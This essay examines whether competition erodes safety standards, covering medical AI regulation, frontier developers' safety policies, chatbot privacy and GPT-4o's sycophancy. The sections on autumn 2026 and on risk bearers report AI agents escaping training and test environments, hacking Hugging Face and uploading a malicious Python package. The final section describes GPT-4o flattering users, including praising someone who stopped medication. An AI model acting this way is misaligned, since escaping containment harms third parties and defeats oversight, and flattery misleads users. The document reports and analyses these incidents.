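The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should not insist on explanations from AI systems. He points out that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They use these drugs because experience and trials show that the drugs help.

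Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasoning that this would prevent sudden death. In a trial published in 1989, 7.7% of patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. London concludes that regulators should demand careful tests of how well a system performs a particular task, and limit its use to that task. Insisting on a more explainable system could harm patients if it is less accurate.

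Epic's model partly supports London's argument. Its formula was available to customers, but hospitals learned how poorly it performed only when researchers tested it. There is also good evidence for some opaque systems. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI to read breast scans found 29% more cancers than those working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

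One reply is that an AI model is less stable than a drug. A lithium tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a model's performance depends on how each hospital records and treats its patients. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 on the same 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A single trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, and hospitals may need to repeat the test locally and after every major update.

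Explanations can also reveal faults that tests on old data miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually gave these patients intensive care, but using the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered them. The researchers noticed the problem because a more transparent model, of the kind Rudin recommends, had learned the same rule. Similarly, anyone who saw antibiotics among the inputs to Epic's model might have suspected that it was responding to treatment doctors had already started instead of warning them.

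London's argument still holds if the test measures what happens to patients when doctors use the system, because that would expose both faults. But of the 1,357 devices that Shroff counts, only 34 were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Until such trials become more common, doctors will often have neither an explanation nor the evidence that London would accept in its place.

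### Approval by resemblance

The FDA clears most AI devices through the 510(k) process. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the company's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists, a company can ask the FDA to assess its device's risks and assign it a regulatory class. Other companies can then use that device as a predicate.

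The comparison can be broad, as it was for Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor. The FDA (2026) cleared the monitor in April by comparing it with Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool for patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. Bayesian Health calls its monitor the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

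| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture ordered | Any adult in an emergency department or admitted to hospital |
| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Timing | One prediction | Continuous monitoring |
| Result | A score and one of four risk categories | A flag for high risk |

Monitoring everybody is harder. Suppose a tool catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. About 77% of its alerts are correct if 30% of the patients have sepsis, but only about 20% are correct if 3% have it. Resemblance to ImmunoScore is therefore weak evidence of how many false alarms the new monitor will raise, and the reliability of the clearance depends on the quality of the company's own test data.

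When devices are cleared by comparison with earlier ones, a flaw can pass from one device to the next. The best-known case is a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR. The FDA cleared one version in 2005 without a clinical trial because it resembled earlier implants, and the manufacturer recalled the ASR in 2010 after too many had failed early. Standards can also fall gradually. If each new device may be two percentage points less accurate than the one it is compared with, five clearances could reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. The FDA can limit this by setting fixed requirements for a type of device, as the rules for sepsis software allow.

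Epic's first model reached hospitals without going through this process, so the process did not cause its failure. Even a fairly weak review might have helped if it had required a test on patients from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

### Why drug companies run trials

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company generally has to show in controlled trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Resemblance to an older drug isn't enough, except for generic copies with the same active ingredient. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the drug industry to explain why strong competition doesn't have to become a race to the bottom. Companies compete to finish first, but one that cuts safety testing risks rejection by the regulator, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Doctors and insurers also prefer drugs backed by good evidence.

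Another reason drug companies pay for trials is that patents and other legal protections keep copies off the market for years, which lets a successful company recover the cost. Under 510(k), a company that pays for a large trial of an AI device may soon face a rival that uses the device as its predicate and runs a smaller test. If hospitals can't tell which evidence is better, the first company has little to gain from the larger trial.

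Drug approval has limits too. The FDA approved OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, in 1995. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself describes how the drug's maker kept marketing it aggressively despite knowing about the risk of addiction. Approval sets a minimum standard for entering the market, but it doesn't stop a company from making exaggerated claims afterwards, and patients may be harmed for years before courts or regulators act.

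Requiring a drug-style trial for every AI device would also be expensive, and a company might update its software before the trial finished. Regulators could instead reserve large trials for tools that change treatment, and require hospitals to test the rest on their own patients before switching on the alerts. Large university hospitals already have the staff for this, but many small hospitals would need somebody else to do the testing.

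## AI companies' safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have mostly set their own safety standards, unlike drug companies. Since 2023, the leading developers have published policies on how dangerous a model would have to be before they added safeguards or stopped work on it. These policies offer an unusually direct test of whether competition lowers standards, because the companies wrote down what they would do and later explained why they had changed those commitments.

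Competition has clearly weakened some of AI companies' safety commitments. There is less evidence that it has weakened their safeguards, and in autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work despite the competition.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. Each set of safeguards had a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL), such as ASL-2 or ASL-3. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

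Anthropic's safety promise always had an exception for rivals, which the company widened in October 2024. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 change added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

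Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies do. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter steps that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

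| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals, and otherwise decide case by case |
| Safeguards for future models | Numbered levels, with the higher ones left for later | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | No public list | A published roadmap, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding |
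| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from 2024 | Reports on the overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Advice from experts | A published review, compulsory only for the most capable models and only if Anthropic has removed important information from the public report |

The additions have some value, but they mostly govern how Anthropic makes and explains a decision, whereas the old promise limited what it could decide. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models pose the same one. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are already doing, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and appoints some of its directors.

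### The clauses about rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
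| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that people worried about a race fear most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months away from a highly capable model, and one rival has weak safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every rival is careful. A single reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from both promises, much as the most reckless developer sets the limit for everyone in Polborn's model. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have good reason to hide.

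Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The April revision made explicit that the company could still pause in other situations. In version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing. This is a statement of intent, and it is hard to hold the company to it.

The July revision also clarified one test of whether a model counts as highly capable, which is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, if models normally improve as much in a year as a ninefold increase in resources would allow, double the pace would be 81-fold (9 × 9). If progress would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, but AI kept it at ninefold, AI would be responsible for half of the progress. The model would still not pass this test, because the overall pace had not changed. Anthropic reasons that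 such a trend would probably continue steadily instead of accelerating. That may be right, but it means the commitments about rivals could start to apply rather late.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer, stating only that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

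Between October 2024 and April 2025, the three companies made their standards depend on one another. They may have copied each other, or reached the same conclusion independently because they had the same problem.

### Did rivalry lower the standard?

Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 comes close to the definition of a race to the bottom. It describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened its promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

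The appendix provides even better evidence, because in it Anthropic states what it would do without close rivals, something outsiders usually have to guess. If it had a clear lead, it would hold a dangerous model back until it could show that the risk was contained, but it makes no such promise about the same model if a careless rival is close behind.

Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons when it announced the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, politics had moved away from safety and towards economic competitiveness, so governments did not introduce the rules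 that Anthropic had hoped for. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to stop relying on fixed levels and lists of controls, but they don't explain why a delay should depend on what competitors do. The argument from impossibility also relies on competition more than it first appears to. A company that can't secure a model against foreign spies could decide not to build it, but Anthropic rejects that option mainly because others would build such models anyway. Politics seems to have contributed mainly through the government's failure to bind every company to the same rule, which left Anthropic with the collective action problem.

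Some earlier changes fit a more innocent explanation. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. The company responded by requiring full tests every six months instead of every three, because it judged that rushed tests were worse. This weakened the written commitment but may have improved the testing.

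In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, Anthropic decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers the standard addressed came mainly from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from theft by a few employees. This reasoning is plausible, but a company under pressure to launch would also have wanted the change then, so this change is harder to judge.

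The evidence above concerns companies' promises rather than their conduct. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. Nobody has identified a dangerous model that Anthropic released in 2026 but would have held back under the old rules.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Some evidence, mostly from 2024 and 2025, suggests that competition has affected what companies do. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past. The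 eight people said OpenAI was under pressure to release models quickly and keep its competitive edge. A person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation could well explain some of the reduction, and a model that differs only slightly from the last one needs less testing than a completely new one. But automated tests check for problems somebody has already thought of, so they are a poor replacement for two months of exploration. The sources were anonymous, and people unhappy with a company's safety work are more likely to talk to reporters.

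Late reports are easier to verify. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety results about three weeks later. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report in August. People were using both models before outsiders could read about the risks. The delays don't prove that the companies skipped tests, since they may have finished testing before writing up the results.

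The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for slower AI development, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on safety in July 2025. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel's standards are debatable, but some companies did much more than others while competing in the same industry, so rivalry leaves companies a fair amount of choice.

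### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial competition causes a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also cause a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives recruiting as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice, and that customers and the media can have a similar effect.

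The spread of safety policies gives the theory some support. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such policies. But Anthropic's example wasn't the only reason companies adopted them, because governments were also pressing for them from the start. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

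Recruiting can also reward companies only for what recruits can see. Recruits can read a company's published policy but can't see how good its tests are, which is another case of the lemons problem. The clauses about rivals also suggest that companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as each other's safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has a more basic objection. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead therefore encourages companies to race towards both better safety practices and AI far more capable than people. If even the best safety practices are inadequate for such AI, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. A company in second place could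 still set an example, as Amodei also accepts, while adding less to the pressure to move faster.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. If good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, as Amodei thinks, then getting every company to copy the most careful one is very valuable. If they can't, speeding up every company does more harm than the safety practices they copy can undo.

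### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety commitments are more credible when people outside the company can check them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

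The comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' independence, because they work under agreements with the companies they examine, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. The aviation case also suggests some caution, because FAA-authorised employees inside Boeing knew of concerns about MCAS and did not pass them on. METR's staff are more independent in one respect, since Anthropic does not employ them.

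METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in the risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

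The review therefore helped reduce the information asymmetry, since readers could not have learned this from the public report. It is less reassuring about the safeguards. If the risk is low mainly because models are still limited, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too, and in February Anthropic weakened its promise to wait for those safeguards.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

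Both companies then supported slowing down, which a simple theory of racing would not predict. In September an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company paused work on its strongest models. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but did not put a figure on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had also called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

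On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if safety has not improved enough by January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay.

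Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety research sooner if it considers the model safe to use internally. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which each model speeds up the development of the next. A company that trained four such models a year would go 56 days without using the newest one for capabilities research, but it could keep using the previous model, so its progress would be delayed by less than 56 days.

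Amodei proposes a compulsory industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. This is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The difference roughly indicates how much competition matters to the company, since it would accept a much longer delay if its competitors had to accept it too. This fits Dziuda's explanation of why a company in a race might sincerely ask for regulation. Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that it may extend, so the difference could shrink.

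OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman want companies to share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

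OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed the measure, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI also hasn't named a first limit, an enforcer or a penalty for breaking the limit.

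These actions are evidence against the strongest version of the racing argument, in which no company can slow down alone, but they are small, recent and reversible. Anthropic may have been able to give up six weeks because it was doing well, having raised $81 billion less than two weeks earlier in the largest share offering on record. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, though technology shares were recovering and two stock indexes were adding the company at the time.

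### What is locked in?

A company can rewrite its safety policy in a day, so these policies are not locked in. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic publishes a separate document to comply with such laws, which leaves it free to revise its voluntary policy.

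The shared expectation behind the policies could last longer. If every developer's safeguards depend on what the others do, none has a strong reason to move first, and a low standard can persist even though all of them would prefer a higher one. But conditional promises can also help companies out of this position. Suppose three developers would each delay a dangerous model if the other two did. All three go ahead if they can't see what the others are doing, but once each can verify that the others are waiting, their promises require all three to wait. The companies need reliable information about each other, but they don't have to replace anything, so they don't face the switching costs that kept the old coal wagons in use.

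Released models are harder to take back. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, anyone can make copies that nobody can recall. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but its customers may have built products around it. Anthropic also has public shareholders now. Boeing's experience suggests that shareholders can put pressure on a company even when it isn't short of money. However, Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh its mission against profit.

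Regulation could also entrench the largest AI companies. When Anthropic proposed strict federal rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objected that a threshold based on computing power could cover smaller developers. But Anthropic's proposal would cover only companies that also had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would exempt most start-ups. The largest companies could still afford compliance more easily than a rival that had just reached the thresholds.

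### Who bears the risk, and what could end the race

These models are used for demanding work despite weak safeguards, and they can harm people who never chose to use them. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that AI models had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public library of the Python programming language. These are clear externalities, but nobody has shown that a weakened policy caused them.

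Nothing has ended the race so far. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to leaving the remedy to the industry, particularly to the company that is winning. Amodei doesn't ask for that either. His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but doubts it would be enough alone.

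Until such a law exists, the evaluators may be the best available check. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies allowed it, METR could tell each whether the other's safeguards were strong, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic's second promise to delay requires. But that promise applies only if every close rival is careful, so a developer that refused to admit evaluators could still prevent it from taking effect.

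## Chatbots, personal data and user rights

AI companies' safety policies mainly address catastrophes, but chatbot users face more everyday problems. A company can reuse what they type in confidence, or train a model to please them when they need honest advice. By 2026 the leading American chatbot companies were training their models on consumers' conversations by default. Competition probably contributed to this, but the best-documented precedent, Facebook, suggests that too little competition can also lead a company to lower its standards.

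### Facebook's promise not to track people

Dina Srinivasan, a former advertising executive, argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019) that Facebook competed on privacy while it had strong rivals and withdrew protections once users could not easily leave. When Facebook opened in 2004, MySpace was the larger network. Both were free, so Facebook needed an advantage other than price. Anyone could join MySpace and, by default, see anyone's profile. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address and showed their profiles only to friends and classmates. It also promised not to "use cookies to collect private information from any user".

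A cookie is a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer to recognise them later. A company can normally read its cookies only when the visitor's browser contacts the company's servers. But if a newspaper puts Facebook's code on its pages, every reader's browser contacts Facebook too, and Facebook can learn which article the reader opened. Since Facebook knew its users' real names, it could link the article to a named user.

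| Year | What Facebook did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Launched Beacon, which reported what users did on other websites | A petition gathered 50,000 signatures within days, some partner companies left, and Facebook retreated |
| 2009 | Promised users a vote on changes to its privacy rules | Its founder said this would increase users' trust |
| 2010 | Offered websites a "Like" button containing its code, and said it would not use the data for advertising | More than 50,000 websites added its buttons and similar tools within a week |
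| 2012 | Proposed to abolish the votes | 88% of voters objected, but only about 589,000 people voted and the result was binding only if 30% of users took part |
| 2014 | Announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites for advertising | Users stayed |

In 2007 MySpace had twice as many users as Facebook. By 2014 most rivals had closed, and Facebook had more than a billion users. Anyone who left would have lost touch with friends who stayed. In a 2018 customer satisfaction survey, Facebook scored lower than almost every American airline, yet it was still gaining users. Srinivasan takes this as a sign that users had nowhere else to go.

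If Srinivasan is right, rivals kept Facebook's privacy standard up and it fell when they disappeared, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Facebook first benefited from increasing returns, as each new member made it more useful to the next, and lowered the standard afterwards.

### Was weak competition the cause?

Srinivasan's own evidence shows that competition restrained Facebook only partly. In 2007 a security researcher found that Beacon sent Facebook information even about users who had clicked "No, Thanks". Researchers later found that the Like button also sent Facebook information about people who had never clicked it. Facebook therefore collected this data while it still had rivals. Competition restrained the practices that users could see, as the market for lemons would predict.

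The timing may have other explanations. Facebook first sold shares to the public in 2012 and needed to increase its advertising revenue. It might have started using the data in 2014 even if it had faced a strong rival, especially one that was doing the same.

In November 2025 a US federal judge rejected the government's broader claim that the company, now called Meta, was an illegal monopoly (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025). People turned to TikTok and YouTube when Facebook and Instagram went offline, and the judge found that Meta's apps had improved continuously. But the ruling addressed whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, not whether Facebook had one in 2014, before TikTok existed.

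A group of users brought a case closer to Srinivasan's theory. Their economist argued that, with more competition, Facebook would have paid users $5 a month for their data. The judge excluded this evidence as unsupported and ended the case in September 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge sides with Meta in antitrust action* (2025). The users have appealed. The ruling depended on whether they could prove an economic injury, so it doesn't show that Facebook kept its promises.

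There is also little evidence that competition generally protects privacy. In *Antitrust & Privacy*, James Cooper and John Yun compared privacy ratings for websites in 37 categories and found no systematic relationship between the ratings and market concentration. Bamberger and Corren (2026), in *Untangling Privacy and Competition*, argue that promoting competition often makes privacy worse. For example, if a regulator made a dominant company share its data with rivals, more companies would have the data. Protecting privacy can also conflict with competition, as Apple's rules for iPhone apps show. In 2021 Apple started requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. France's competition authority later fined Apple €150 million over how it had introduced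 the rule.

Bamberger and Corren accept that a dominant company can lock users into worsening privacy terms. Facebook is a plausible example, but that doesn't mean adding competitors would have restored privacy.

### Enshittification

The writer Cory Doctorow has a broader account of how online services get worse. Doctorow (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, praised Srinivasan's paper, and three years later coined the word "enshittification" for a process with three main stages:

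1. A service treats its users well, often at a loss, until they depend on it.
2. It then makes the service worse for users to benefit business customers, such as advertisers and publishers, until they depend on it too.
3. Finally it takes as much as it can from both groups and leaves just enough value to keep them from going.

Doctorow argues that companies always want to profit at users' expense, but four forces hold them back: competitors, regulators, employees who refuse to go along, and tools that let users change the service or take their data elsewhere. In his view, a service gets worse because these forces weaken, not because the company becomes greedier.

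Srinivasan's argument covers one promise by one company, while Doctorow also explains why publishers who installed the Like button could end up worse off. Facebook could use data from the button to sell advertisers access to a newspaper's readers for less than the newspaper charged. The weakness of Doctorow's account is that he doesn't say when a service will decline, and people may disagree about whether it has. The judge in the government's case, for instance, thought users preferred strangers' videos to more posts from friends.

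Chatbots could follow the same path. Companies offer them free or cheaply, often at a loss, and some have begun to sell advertising. But the later stages depend on users being unable to leave, and it is much less clear that this is true of chatbots than of social networks.

### Training on conversations

In spring 2025, Stanford researchers King, Klyman and colleagues examined 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), they concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, after accounting for a change Anthropic announced that August. Amazon's policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

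They also found that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, and that some kept chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Users would have struggled to find this out themselves because the information was scattered. Piecing together OpenAI's practices alone required reading six documents.

Business customers get better terms. AI companies generally don't train on these customers' data unless they agree to it, so a law firm's conversations have more protection than those of someone at home asking about a divorce. A large customer can also read the contract and refuse to sign, which an individual can't realistically do.

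Anthropic had been the exception in August 2024, when ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that its chatbot, Claude, did not train on users' questions by default, while the social network X had turned on training for its chatbot Grok without publicising it. A year later, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train on new and resumed chats if users allowed it, and would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to decide whether to allow this by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic called this a choice, but King and colleagues count it as training by default because users have to opt out.

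Anthropic's decision to train on chats looks like a race to the bottom, but the company might have made the same decision without rivals. It was the last large company with a stricter standard, and it adopted its rivals' weaker one. King and colleagues link the demand for chats to a race for training data, as developers run short of new text on the web. But Anthropic said it wanted better models and better detection of misuse, and did not mention its rivals. OpenAI and Google were already training on chats, so Anthropic's decision cannot explain theirs.

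By mid-2026 the main consumer chatbots differed more in how easily users could opt out than in their default settings. The table is based mainly on Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*.

| Chatbot | How to refuse training | Drawback or exception |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | One switch | Applies only to future conversations |
| Gemini (Google) | Turn off saved activity | The user also loses chat history and some personalised features |
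| Claude (Anthropic) | One switch | Anthropic may still use chats flagged by its safety systems to improve those systems |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | One switch | Applies only to future conversations |
| Meta AI | No simple switch in the United States | People in the EU and UK can file a formal objection |
| Grok (xAI) | Two switches, for chats and for activity on X | Changing one does not change the other |

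Few people are likely to change these settings. Srinivasan cites an early study of more than 4,000 students on Facebook in which only 1.2% had changed their privacy settings. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, also found that with at least two chatbots, clicking thumbs up or down can override a user's refusal for the whole conversation.

### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. Personalised advertising is on by default. If memory is also on, OpenAI can use past chats and stored memories to choose advertisements, Christakis reports. OpenAI says that advertisers can't see the conversations and that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Meta had gone further in late 2025, when it began using conversations with its chatbot to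 target advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Tom's Guide found no way to opt out.

Advertising lets people use a capable model without paying, and many would choose that. The concern is how much conversations reveal. Someone who would type only "headache nausea" into a search engine might tell a chatbot how long the symptoms have lasted, what they are afraid of and why they can't afford a doctor. Advertising also rewards a company for keeping people talking, even when a short answer would serve them better.

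A likely reason OpenAI introduced advertising is that it needed to pay for hundreds of millions of free users. It wasn't matching its closest rivals, because the Gemini and Claude chatbots had no advertising at the time. Anthropic ran commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl promising to keep Claude free of advertising. It was competing on quality, as Facebook did against MySpace. If Srinivasan is right, Anthropic should keep this promise as long as its customers can easily leave.

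### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a clear example of a chatbot that pleased users against their interests. Developers train such models partly with reward signals, which score some answers higher than others. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and training compares a frank answer with a flattering one.

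| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 8 | 5 |
| Score from users' ratings | 6 | 9 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 70% | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Total if the main signal counts for 40% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

A model can learn to flatter without being told to. Once users' ratings count for more than half of the total score, flattering answers score higher, and training makes them more common. OpenAI later said that the new signal from users' ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

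After an update, GPT-4o praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

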